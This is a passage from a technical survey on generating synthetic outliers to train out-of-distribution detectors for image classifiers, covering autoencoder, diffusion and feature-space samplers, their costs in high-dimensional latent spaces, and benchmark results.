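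Their detector scores an input by its reconstruction error $e(x)$. Besides lowering the error on training images, each training step raises it on "negative" images $x'$ drawn from the model, by following the gradient of

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[e(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{x'\sim\text{model}}\big[e(x')\big].$$

The method finds negatives by searching the latent space for codes whose decoded images the autoencoder reconstructs well, then adjusting the pixels of those images. It therefore searches for and removes the same blind spots that Bouman and Heskes found on their grids.

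Many negatives will be ordinary digits, especially late in training, but they do little harm. The data term lowers the error on those digits while the negative term raises it, and the two effects cancel once the model's distribution matches the data.

Yoon and colleagues also compared starting points for the search. The table gives the AUROC for unseen MNIST digits, including the four that were hardest for the plain autoencoder on average across its rivals.

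| Unseen digit | No negatives | Search starts at training images | Search starts from noise or earlier negatives | Search starts from decoded codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| 7 | 0.542 | 0.537 | 0.509 | 0.975 |
| 9 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.934 |
| Average of all ten | 0.677 | 0.679 | 0.682 | 0.955 |

Negatives helped only when the search started from decoded codes. On house numbers, the same change in training raised the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 model from 0.175 to 0.920, even though nobody had verified that the negatives were outliers.

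The result applies only partly to samplers used to train a separate classifier. The normalised autoencoder generates new negatives throughout training, based on where it is currently weak, whereas Soft Brownian Offset generates a fixed set without using the detector. The normalised autoencoder also adjusts the pixels of its negatives, so they can become images the decoder could not produce. The study is good evidence that decoded images can be valuable for training, but weaker evidence that points outside the latent data are a good source of them.

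### Checking the outliers

The most direct way to check whether a decoded image is an outlier is to have people label it. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) provides a protocol for images made by changing latent codes. Two people looked at each image and either named its class or marked it as invalid, for example as "not a handwritten digit". The study used 364 participants and counted how many images both assessors judged valid or both judged invalid. It assessed test images that had caused a classifier to make a mistake, which were meant to be valid, whereas outlier training needs mostly invalid images that still look similar to the data.

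A small sample is enough to find serious problems. If people recognise 40 of 200 decoded outliers as ordinary digits, the estimated rate of false outliers is 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Repeating the count at several latent distances would show how far a code can move before the decoded image stops looking like a digit. The sample should also include original images and images decoded from codes that were not moved, because people may reject a digit only because it is blurred.

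An independent detector can check many more images. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) trained a VAE to detect whether test images belonged to the training distribution. They applied it to images from three programs that generate tests by changing pixels, and it classified 42% of the images as invalid on average. They then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, to see how much the results depended on the model.

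The reliability of such a check depends on its detector. Dola and colleagues set the threshold for digits using pictures of clothing, which are much easier to recognise as OOD than images that are nearly digits. They also avoided CIFAR-10 as training data because VAEs trained on it can assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, PixelCNN++ had an average AUROC of only 0.545 on unseen digits. A VAE is particularly unreliable for checking images from another VAE, because it assigns high likelihood to the same soft, simple shapes that the other VAE produces.

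*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compares automated and human judgments of validity across several kinds of generator. It also cites an earlier finding by Riccio and Tonella that artificial images that cause mistakes are more likely to be invalid when the classifier being tested is good. A developer who keeps only the decoded outliers that fool a model may therefore be collecting meaningless images.

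The easiest check is to re-encode the decoded image. Suppose a sampler moves a code from (2, 0) to (4, 0), and the encoder maps the decoded image to (2.1, 0.1). The decoder has probably returned an ordinary image, so the developer can discard it. If the encoder instead maps the image to (3.9, 0.1), the decoded image reflects the move.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the image is an outlier. The slanted 1s of Bouman and Heskes would pass, because their codes belong in a sparse region. Reconstruction error doesn't help either. If the encoder exactly undoes the decoder at a code $z'$, so that $h(g(z'))=z'$, the autoencoder rebuilds the image $g(z')$ without error, whatever it shows. The figure that was not a digit had an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training image, because real images, unlike decoded ones, contain details that a two-number code cannot hold.

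For larger latent spaces, where a grid is impractical, Bouman and Heskes suggest using gradients to search for codes that decode to anomalous images the autoencoder still reconstructs well. A person or an independent model still has to decide which of the candidates are outliers. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a related problem with newer image generators, whose rules for locating the boundary between valid and OOD images it describes as unreliable.

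## What does the method cost as images, datasets and latent spaces grow?

Most of the experiments so far used digits, clothing or photographs of at most 64 × 64 pixels. Möller and colleagues argue that the null-space method of Vernekar and colleagues would struggle with larger images because VAEs do not generate them well enough and because the method needs a Jacobian over the whole dataset, which takes a lot of computation. They are right about image quality, although their own sampler has the same weakness. Computation is a much smaller problem, because a shortcut that needs little of it gives nearly the same outliers. Long latent codes are a harder problem, which Möller and colleagues do not mention, because they have far too many directions to cover.

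### A 90-gigabyte basis that nobody needs

The null-space method moves a training image at right angles to the decoder's surface. It uses a separate Jacobian for each training image, which the program can discard after making that image's outliers. Memory use therefore depends on the size of an image, not on the number of images.

For an image of $n$ numbers and a code of $d$ numbers, the Jacobian $J$ has $n\times d$ entries. A full basis for the directions at right angles to the surface has $n\times(n-d)$. With the 776 such directions of MNIST, the basis takes up 2.4 MB at four bytes per entry. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and with a code of 128 numbers the basis takes up

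$$150{,}528\times150{,}400\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx 90\ \text{GB}.$$

Doubling the width and height of the image would multiply this by 16.

Each outlier needs only one random direction, however, and a program can find one without the basis. It draws a random Gaussian vector $u$ and subtracts the part that runs along the surface:

$$v=u-J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top u.$$

Multiplying by $J^\top$ gives $J^\top v=J^\top u-J^\top u=0$, so $v$ is at right angles to the surface. Scaled to length 1, $v$ is equally likely to point in any direction in the null space, as the method requires. For the toy decoder at the code $(2,0)$, the vector $u=(0,0,1)$ gives $v=(-4/17,\,0,\,1/17)$, which is parallel to $(-4,0,1)$, the direction found earlier. For the large colour image, the largest object in memory is now the Jacobian, at 77 MB.

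Computing the Jacobian still takes time, because each column takes about as long as running the decoder once. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* reports an average of 11.92 milliseconds per image for a VAE trained on ImageNet, using a consumer graphics card. At that speed, computing 128 columns takes about 1.5 seconds per image, or 23 days for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. A developer could shorten this by processing images in batches or using only some of them, but the objection of Möller and colleagues has some merit here.

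Leaving out the Jacobian removes the problem. For MNIST, only about 1% of a random direction's squared length lies along the surface, so plain noise gives almost the same outliers as noise computed with the Jacobian. For the large image the share is 128/150,528, or less than 0.1%, so the match improves as images grow, as long as the codes stay short.

### The nearest-neighbour search

Soft Brownian Offset (SBO) needs no Jacobian, but after every step it measures the distance to the nearest training code. Suppose the user wants $M$ outliers, an average walk takes $k$ steps, and there are $N$ training codes of $D$ numbers each. A simple search compares the new position with all $N$ codes, and each comparison takes about $D$ multiplications. The total is of the order of

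$$M\times k\times N\times D.$$

For MNIST with 8 latent dimensions, 60,000 outliers and 10 steps per walk, this gives

$$60{,}000\times10\times60{,}000\times8\approx2.9\times10^{11}.$$

Large photographs need longer codes. The latent vectors of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, have 16,384 numbers in the same benchmark, and a picture half as wide and half as high would need 4,096. With codes of 4,096 numbers and one outlier for each ImageNet training image, the total is

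$$1.28\times10^6\times10\times1.28\times10^6\times4{,}096\approx6.7\times10^{16},$$

about 230,000 times as much as for MNIST.

A graphics processor that sustains 10 trillion multiplications a second would finish the MNIST search in a fraction of a second and the ImageNet search in about two hours. The ImageNet codes take up 21 GB, which fits in the memory of one large card. If much shorter steps raised the average walk to 100 steps, the ImageNet search would take 19 hours. But 100,000 outliers may be plenty, and with 10 steps per walk they would take about nine minutes.

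In small latent spaces, an index can avoid many of the comparisons. SBO only needs to check whether any training code lies within the threshold distance, and the software package *SNN* performs this kind of search. It first compares points by their position along the first principal component, the line along which the data vary most. If two points are farther apart than the threshold along that line, they must also be farther apart than the threshold in the full space, so SNN can skip the pair. The results are exact, and its developers report that it is often faster than two standard tree-based indexes.

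Such indexes help less in high dimensions. If codes follow a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, two codes are about 90 units apart but typically differ by only one or two units along any fixed direction. Comparing codes along one direction therefore rules out almost none of them. An index can still work well if the codes vary mainly in a few directions, as those of real data often do.

The search also takes little time compared with the rest of the method. The ImageNet VAE in the benchmark took 42 hours to train, and decoding 1.28 million outliers with it would take about four more. Diffusion decoders are much slower per image, so with them the search is an even smaller share of the total.

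### Too many directions to cover

Vernekar and colleagues worry more about the number of outliers than about the Jacobian. Surrounding the data in all 776 directions would take many outliers per training image, which they call "quite expensive".

That is an understatement. Pick a target direction, then draw random directions until one falls within 60° of it. This is a loose standard, since 60° is two thirds of a right angle. The average number of draws is:

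| Dimensions | Random directions needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 20 | about 100 |
| 128 | about 1 billion |
| 776 | about $10^{50}$ |

A few thousand outliers cover the directions well in the 8 latent dimensions that Vernekar and colleagues use for MNIST. No computer could cover 776 dimensions this way, and covering 128 dimensions for every training image would be impractical.

Full coverage may be unnecessary, because a classifier generalises from the outliers it has seen. Vernekar and colleagues cite their detection results as evidence that a few outliers per image are enough, but they did not report how detection changed with the number of outliers. Most of the improvement probably comes from their decoded Type II outliers, which need to cover only 8 latent dimensions, so the results are weak evidence about covering the other 776 dimensions.

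Adding noise is also a poor way to make any particular change, because a random unit vector in 776 dimensions typically has a component of only $1/\sqrt{776}\approx0.036$ along any given direction. A noise step of length 1 therefore barely moves a 0 towards a Q, even though the two differ by a single stroke.

All of this evidence comes from small greyscale images. Vernekar and colleagues left CIFAR and ImageNet to future work, and Vernekar's 2020 thesis, *Training Reject-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, again makes its comparisons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

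Long codes also leave the decoder untrained on most of the latent space. Suppose a VAE encodes each training image as a cloud half as wide as the prior in each of $D$ dimensions. Each cloud then fills about $2^{-D}$ of the prior's volume. Without overlap, 60,000 clouds could fill a space of 15 dimensions, but only 6% of one with 20 dimensions and practically none of one with 128. More data barely helps, since the 1.28 million images of ImageNet could fill a space of only 20 dimensions.

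*Improving the Generation of VAEs with High Dimensional Latent Spaces* (Ascarate and Lebrat, 2025) agrees with this rough calculation, reporting that beyond about a dozen latent dimensions, a random code from the prior usually decodes to nothing meaningful. Samplers that start from real codes, like SBO, are less affected because the decoder was trained in that region. Samplers that draw a random direction from the centre, like Gaussian Hyperspheric Offset, do not have this advantage.

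### Why the distance setting becomes delicate

More dimensions also change what a distance means. In a standard Gaussian code, the square of each number has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The squared length of the whole code therefore has a mean of $D$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. The length itself is close to $\sqrt D$, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 in any large number of dimensions. As $D$ grows, the codes occupy a shell that gets larger but no thicker:

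| Dimensions $D$ | Typical radius $\sqrt D$ | Radius that contains 99% of codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 3.03 | 2.15 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 4.48 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 6.13 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 1.15 |
| 4,096 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 1.03 |
| 16,384 | 128.0 | 129.6 | 1.01 |

In a two-dimensional latent space, 30% of the real codes lie more than 10% beyond the typical radius, so many outliers sampled at that distance would be ordinary data. In 4,096 dimensions, a radius 10% above the typical one is nine standard deviations too large to be typical, so a developer who wants samples just beyond the data has to set the radius to within a few percent.

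Distances between codes concentrate in the same way. Two independent standard Gaussian codes are about $\sqrt{2D}$ apart, give or take 1. With 1.28 million training codes in 4,096 dimensions, a new in-distribution (ID) code would be about 86 from the nearest training code and about 95 from the farthest. In the two-dimensional cyclist example, a code in the middle of the cloud was about 0.05 from its nearest neighbour, while the average distance between two codes was about 1.8.

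This undermines SBO's use of the nearest neighbour to decide whether a point is an outlier. Suppose a walk starts from a training code at radius 64 and moves 50 units in a random direction. Its nearest neighbour is the code it started from, 50 units away, so the point is closer to the training data than new ID codes are. But a random step in high dimensions is almost at right angles to the code, so the new radius is

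$$\sqrt{64^2+50^2}\approx81,$$

far outside the shell. The point looks ordinary by its nearest neighbour and extreme by its radius.

Setting the threshold from held-out data, which works well in small latent spaces, makes the mismatch worse. The threshold would have to be about 88 to exceed nearly all distances from new ID codes to their nearest neighbours. A walk of that length ends at a radius of about 109, although a radius of 66 is beyond 99% of the data. In a latent space this large, a developer could control the radius directly, or first reduce the codes to the few directions in which they vary most. These figures assume that the codes fill all 4,096 dimensions like a standard Gaussian. If they vary in only 20 directions, the 20-dimensional row of the table is the better guide.

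Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*, study the same effect in detectors that score an input by its latent code. They start from a general theorem about any score $f$ that never changes by more than the distance the code moves. For a standard Gaussian code $z$, such a score satisfies

$$P\big(|f(z)-\mathbb E f(z)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-t^2/4}.$$

The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound. The bound applies to the distance to the nearest training code, so this distance falls in a narrow range for in-distribution data even when its average is large. Ascarate and colleagues argue that such short tails make it harder to separate normal data from anomalies.

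The proposed remedy is to describe each code by a radius and a set of angles, and to train the VAE to push all the angles towards fixed values, so that the codes gather in a small region of the sphere. Shrinking the angles reduces the volume much faster than shrinking the radius does. In 20 dimensions, making every angle 1% smaller removes about 85% of the volume, while doing the same to the radius removes about 17%.

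With a detector based on the three nearest codes, this raised the AUROC from 0.664 to 0.764 for unusual images from a Mars rover, and from 0.741 to 0.789 for odd-looking galaxies. The benefit was less clear at a fixed threshold, where the FPR95 fell from 66% to 62% on the Mars images but rose from 77% to 80% on the galaxies. The results support the idea that a spread-out Gaussian cloud is a poor shape for detecting anomalies, but Ascarate and colleagues did not sample or decode any outliers. Compact codes might make it easier to place outliers just outside the data, or they might only make the decoder steeper.

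### Small steps that add up

A sampler can leave the shell through small steps alone. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in GIFTbench, the test generator from *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. GIFTbench repeatedly changes latent vectors until the decoded image makes a classifier fail. In its Stable Diffusion version, the vector is the random noise from which the diffusion model generates an image, and the model is designed for standard Gaussian noise.

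Suppose each round adds Gaussian noise with variance $\delta$ to each of the vector's $D$ numbers. After $k$ rounds, the variance has grown from 1 to $1+k\delta$, and the average squared length from $D$ to $D(1+k\delta)$. Weissl and colleagues count a vector as out-of-distribution (OOD) when its squared length exceeds the 99th percentile for standard Gaussian vectors. When $D$ is 16,384, that limit is 2.6% above the average, so a total added variance of 0.026 brings a typical vector to it.

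In the experiments, GIFTbench ran for an average of 28 rounds on ImageNet and 9 on driving scenes. At the noise setting used, the calculated probability that the vector is OOD by then is above one half. GIFTbench clips each number to the range seen in the original vectors, but this does not keep the vector in the shell. If every number grows by 2%, the vector leaves the shell even though almost all the numbers stay within their normal range. Clipping also distorts the distribution. For most settings, a statistical test rejected a Gaussian shape within the first 5% of rounds.

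The exact probability is uncertain because the two papers define the noise differently. The GIFTbench paper multiplies standard Gaussian noise by the step size, so the step size is a standard deviation. Weissl and colleagues treat it as a variance. They also list the smaller step size under the "high" setting, while the GIFTbench paper lists the larger one there.

GIFTbench sets its steps as a fraction of the range of the original vectors, which should be about 11 for Gaussian noise. Its larger step is a thousandth of that range, or 0.011. If the step is a standard deviation, 28 rounds add a variance of only 0.0034, and the share of vectors beyond the limit rises from 1% to about 2%. If the step is a variance, as Weissl and colleagues define it, even the smaller step of 0.0011 adds a variance of 0.031 over the same rounds, and about two thirds of the vectors cross the limit. These settings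 come from the published code, which may not match the paper.

Their concern holds under either definition if the search gets stuck, because GIFTbench doubles the step after every round without improvement. If the step starts at a standard deviation of 0.011, five rounds with four doublings add a variance of 0.041, which pushes about nine in ten vectors past the limit. The vectors are therefore most likely to leave the reliable range when the classifier is hard to fool. Nothing in the search then steers them back, since it rewards classifier mistakes and has no penalty for broken images.

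Weissl and colleagues did not measure image quality at different vector lengths, so the evidence that leaving the shell produces poor images is indirect. In a small study with 20 valid responses, people found the original object still present in 46% of the GIFTbench images they rated, compared with 79% for Weissl and colleagues' new generator. That generator differs from GIFTbench in several ways, so the extra vector length may not be the main cause of the gap.

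An outlier sampler can avoid unintended drift by rescaling the vector to a chosen length after every step. A length of $\sqrt D$ keeps the vector in the shell, and a slightly larger length deliberately moves it outside.

### What the decoder loses on photographs

Even a perfectly placed code is of little use if the decoder cannot produce a clear image. For photographs, this is the first limit a developer meets with an ordinary VAE. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* measured it by encoding 100 test images per task with a VAE, decoding the unchanged codes, and giving the results to a classifier trained on real images.

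| Images | Numbers per image | Numbers per code | Classifier's reported accuracy | Decoded images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 400 | 99% | 99% |
| SVHN house numbers | 3,072 | 800 | 95% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 3,072 | 1,024 | 86% | 39% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 150,528 | 512 | 75% | 25% |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 150,528 | 512 | 75% | 14% |

The 75% is the classifier's accuracy over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it is only a rough baseline for pizzas and teddy bears. The decline is still steep, since the classifier failed on 86 of 100 teddy bears after decoding alone. Outliers decoded by this VAE would be degraded in the same way.

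The size of the code does not fully explain the losses. Compression is mild for CIFAR-10, where the codes are a third as long as the images, yet the classifier could not recognise most of the decoded images. The study tested only one VAE per dataset, so other architectures might do better. Longer training may not help, since the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving.

Blur is the main limit with short codes. Longer codes can preserve more detail, and Ascarate and colleagues note that complex images need many latent dimensions. But every added dimension makes the distance harder to set and the latent space harder to cover, and coverage becomes the main limit when codes are long.

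Poor decoding is a greater problem for SBO than for the null-space method that Möller and colleagues criticise, because SBO decodes every outlier, while the null-space method adds noise to the original image and uses the decoder only to choose a direction. Möller and colleagues tested SBO on only one kind of image, MNIST digits, which VAEs reproduce well.

Human judgments in the benchmark also show the decline from digits to photographs. The search started only from decoded images that the classifier recognised, then moved their codes until the classifier made a mistake. With the larger step size, both assessors accepted 73 of the 99 resulting MNIST images as digits, but only 12 of the 39 CIFAR-10 images as real-world objects. They accepted all 14 teddy-bear images, but those came from the few teddy bears that the classifier still recognised after decoding.

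## What changes when a diffusion model does the decoding, or when nothing is decoded?

VAEs blur photographs. A developer can avoid this by decoding the latent points with a large pretrained image generator, or by training the detector on the latent points without decoding them.

### Decoding by removing noise

Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to each image in many small steps until only noise is left, while a network learns to undo the steps. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Stable Diffusion does this in the compressed space of an autoencoder, whose decoder produces the final picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide every step. In "a photo of a hen", the vector for "hen" largely determines the subject. Outlier methods replace this vector, which has 768 numbers, with an unfamiliar one.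 The point they sample therefore represents an altered class name rather than a compressed picture.

Given one code, a diffusion model can draw a different sharp image from each new sample of noise, so unlike a VAE's decoder, it does not have to average the images that share that code.

### Dream-OOD and the space of class names

The sampler needs training images and class names in the same space. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, built such a space for their method, Dream-OOD. They keep the text encoder fixed and train an image encoder whose output $z$ has length 1. For an image of class $y$, with $\mathcal T(y)$ for the vector of the class name, the loss is

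$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathcal T(y)^\top z/t)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathcal T(y_j)^\top z/t)}.$$

The loss is low when $z$ points toward its own class name and away from the others. The constant $t$ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences.

Dream-OOD then measures the distance from each training vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and starts from the most isolated vectors. It makes many copies of one of them, adds Gaussian noise to each, and keeps the copy farthest from its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. It scales this vector to the length of the original word vector, puts it into the prompt and generates an image. Like Soft Brownian Offset, the sampler starts from real data and checks distances to neighbours, but it picks the best of many single steps instead of moving one point repeatedly.

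The images train a classifier through its energy score,

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Logits of 9, 1 and 0 give an energy of −9.0, and logits of 2, 1 and 0 give −2.4. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A small extra network converts the energy into a probability that the input is ID, and training raises this probability for real images and lowers it for generated ones.

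### BOOD and the border between classes

A sparse region need not lie between two classes, where a classifier is most likely to be confused. *BOOD* looks for the borders directly. It builds the same space of class names and classifies each vector by the class name whose direction is most similar. Then it moves each training vector $z$ by repeating

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\,\ell(f(z),y)\big)$$

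until the label changes, where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\alpha=0.015$. Each step makes the correct class less likely, so the number of steps is a rough measure of the distance to the border. The method selects the 5% of vectors that need the fewest steps, pushes them across, adds two more steps and decodes the result.

On CIFAR-100, choosing the starting points mattered as much as moving them. Pushing randomly chosen vectors across the border gave an average FPR95 of 44.3%, compared with 10.7% for vectors that started near the border.

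When they decoded the vectors near the border without moving them and labelled the resulting images as outliers, the FPR95 was 99.6% and the AUROC was 0.078. The detector had learned to reject images that resembled the training data. This is useful evidence about shortcuts because the unmoved images carried the same traces of the diffusion model as the moved ones, and those traces alone did not produce a working detector.

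The researchers tried zero to five extra steps and found that two worked best. They warn that more steps can carry a vector into another class. For example, a vector that starts as a wolf and crosses into "fox" may decode to an ordinary fox.

### Scoring candidates by transport cost

*Beyond Empirical Support* tries to prevent this kind of drift with Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation (SBOG), published in September 2026. For a candidate $z$ and training vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$, it computes an outlier energy, which is unrelated to the classifier's energy score:

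$$E_\varepsilon(z)=-\varepsilon\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-d(z,z_i)/\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Here $d$ is a cost that grows with distance, and $\varepsilon$ controls how quickly the influence of distant points fades. Take three data points on a line, at 0, 1 and 5, with ordinary distance as the cost and $\varepsilon=1$:

| Candidate | Distances to the data | Average of $e^{-d}$ | Outlier energy |
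|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 | 0.408 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 0.107 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 8, 7, 3 | 0.017 | 4.07 |

The name comes from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move probability from one place to another. Suppose the data points have to supply the candidate with one unit of probability, and point $i$ provides a share $w_i$. The outlier energy equals the smallest possible value of

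$$\sum_i w_i\,d(z,z_i)+\varepsilon\sum_i w_i\log(nw_i),$$

which is the cost of the journey plus a penalty for relying on only a few points. For the candidate at 3, the best shares are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. The journey costs 2.16 and the penalty is 0.08, which gives 2.24 again.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the same candidate has an energy of 2.04, close to its distance of 2 from the nearest data point. With $\varepsilon=10$, its energy is 2.32, close to the average distance of 2.33. Raising $\varepsilon$ therefore moves the score from the nearest-neighbour rule of Soft Brownian Offset towards a rule that weighs all the data equally.

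SBOG starts from the training vectors with the highest energy. In the example, the data points have energies of 0.78, 0.77 and 1.07, so it would start from the isolated point at 5. It adds noise to the starting vector 256 times and applies two tests to each result. The result's energy must exceed that of 95% of the class's training vectors, and it must point in nearly the same direction as the class name's vector, which serves as an anchor. SBOG then decodes the highest-energy candidate that passes both tests.

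On the line, the energy threshold could be 1.07, which excludes 0.5. The candidate at 8 has the highest energy, but if the class anchor is at 2 and candidates must be within 4 of it, 8 is too far away and SBOG picks 3.

With the anchor test, 82% of the candidates had their nearest training vector in the intended class, compared with 38% without it. The test makes a vector's class more predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that the decoded image is an outlier.

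The researchers also compared their outlier energy with two other ways of choosing starting vectors, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour and a kernel density estimate, which adds up a small Gaussian bump around every data point. The energy did best on all three of their measures, but one of them includes the energy itself, which favours SBOG. The energy's advantage over the density estimate is surprising because, for vectors of length 1, a cost of one minus the cosine equals half the squared distance, so the energy ranks candidates exactly as a Gaussian density estimate of width $\sqrt\varepsilon$ does. The gap probably comes from different widths or different sets of reference points.

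A test on artificial time series gives more direct evidence, because the researchers knew where the true border lay. SBOG placed 63% of its outliers in the target band, compared with 31% for the density estimate and 23% for random sampling. Its coverage of the border remains weak, averaging 24% and falling to 1.2% in the worst-covered region.

### Benchmark results

Two benchmarks are the most common in this work. Researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-100 or on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, and test it on collections of scenes, textures and other images. The table gives averages over these collections. The first row uses the energy score of a classifier trained without outliers.

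| Method | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 48.7% | 0.895 | 80.2% | 0.771 |
| Lee and colleagues' generator | 85.4% | 0.670 | 87.4% | 0.692 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 0.920 | 40.3% | 0.902 |
| BOOD | 35.4% | 0.924 | 10.7% | 0.974 |
| SBOG | 15.3% | 0.969 | 12.4% | 0.972 |

The diffusion methods do far better than the older adversarial generator. On ImageNet-100, though, ReAct comes close to Dream-OOD without needing any outliers. ReAct caps unusually strong activations inside the network, and its FPR95 was 41.2%.

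The averages for CIFAR-100 obscure a suspicious difference between test collections. BOOD accepted 0.2% of the images from iSUN, 2.1% from LSUN and 40.6% from Places365, although all three are collections of scenes. For Dream-OOD, the figures were 1.1%, 24.3% and 70.9%. Part of the difference may come from content, because Places365 includes forests and roads, which are also CIFAR-100 classes. Differences in how the images were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels may also contribute. Stable Diffusion's output also has to be shrunk to match CIFAR-100, so a detector could learn the traces of resizing, much as one trained on a VAE's output could learn blur. Processing all the collections and the generated images the same way would test this.

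### The decoder takes most of the generation time

BOOD reports how long each stage took on CIFAR-100. Building the space of class names took 0.6 hours, finding the outlier vectors 0.1 hours, generating 100,000 images 7.5 hours and training the detector 8.5 hours. Decoding therefore took about 0.27 seconds per image, and the images filled 11.7 GB. Dream-OOD took almost the same total time, about 16.7 hours.

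SBOG accepts 10,000 vectors per class and decodes each once, which makes a million images for 100 classes. At BOOD's speed, that would take 75 hours. The researchers used an Nvidia A100 graphics card with 40 GB of memory, so their actual time may differ. BOOD used 1,000 images per class, so some of SBOG's advantage on ImageNet-100 may come from giving its detector ten times as many outliers.

### Five billion other pictures

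Du and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as needing only the ID data and the class names from the developer. But the Stable Diffusion model it uses was trained on five billion pairs of images and captions. That is about 100,000 times as many images as a VAE trained only on CIFAR-100 would use, since CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images.

Stable Diffusion's training on extra pictures removes one of the VAE's basic limits, because it lets the model draw objects that never appear in the ID data. It also makes the two decoders harder to compare fairly, because better detection may come from the extra pictures rather than from the diffusion process or the sampler. A fairer comparison would train both decoders on the same pictures and give them the same latent points.

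The extra pictures also complicate the benchmarks. Stable Diffusion has learned what plants, bedrooms and woven cloth look like, and these also appear in the test collections. If an altered "hen" decodes to a close-up of a plant, the detector trains on something very like the test outliers, even though nobody chose plants for the training set. This may be welcome in practice, but it weakens the claim that the detector can recognise things it has never seen. A developer could measure the overlap by finding the most similar test image for each generated outlier, then repeat the test without the outliers that match too closely.

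The advantage shrinks for specialised data. The BOOD paper predicts weaker results when the ID data differ greatly from the diffusion model's training images. Even with sharper decoding, the user must still choose how far from the ID data to sample, through the noise level in Dream-OOD, the number of extra steps in BOOD or the threshold in SBOG.

### Virtual outliers that never become images

Skipping the decoder avoids blur, the traces a decoder leaves in its output, and any limits on what it can draw. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed virtual outlier synthesis, which works with a classifier's features, the numbers that enter its last layer. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* presents VOS and Dream-OOD as parts of the same framework.

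VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a separate mean $\hat\mu_k$ for each class but one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for all classes. It samples from these Gaussians and keeps only points whose density is below a small threshold. For a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, a threshold of 0.0016 keeps the outermost 1% of samples, which lie more than 3.03 standard deviations from the mean. The idea resembles the ellipsoids of Vernekar and colleagues, but VOS works in the classifier's feature space instead of a VAE's latent space.

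VOS feeds an outlier $v$ directly into the last layer, which computes its logits as $W^\top v$. It then trains the detector on the energy of these logits, as in Dream-OOD. Because the features change during training, VOS keeps a queue of recent features for each class and repeatedly refits the Gaussians to them. The outliers therefore change with the classifier, while a set of decoded images stays fixed.

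Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detectors, which find and label the separate objects in a picture. For a detector trained on driving scenes, VOS lowered the FPR95 on unfamiliar objects from 60.1% to 44.3% in one test collection and from 55.0% to 35.5% in another, without reducing accuracy on familiar objects. VOS, which decodes nothing, also did better than the poorly decoded outlier images from Lee and colleagues' generator, which gave 57.0% and 50.6%.

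The gains do not carry over to every task. In *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, Gao, He and Pu (2024) trained VOS on CIFAR-100 and got an average FPR95 of 60.3%, worse than the 55.8% for the same energy score without outliers. Classification accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.0%.

### Outliers in the directions where data hardly vary

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), from March 2026, replaces random sampling with chosen directions. For each class it finds the principal components of the features and sets aside the main ones, which together explain 90% of the variance. Along one of the remaining directions $v$, it places an outlier at

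$$z=\hat\mu+\alpha v.$$

To choose $\alpha$, the method scores held-out ID features by their squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean. It finds the values of $\alpha$ at which the outlier's score equals the 95th and 99th percentiles of those scores, then picks $\alpha$ at random between those two values.

Suppose the features have two dimensions with variances of 4 and 0.25. For Gaussian data, the two percentiles are 5.99 and 9.21. In the direction with the smaller variance, $\alpha$ lies between $\sqrt{0.25\times5.99}\approx1.22$ and $\sqrt{0.25\times9.21}\approx1.52$. A feature 1.5 from the mean in the other direction would be quite ordinary.

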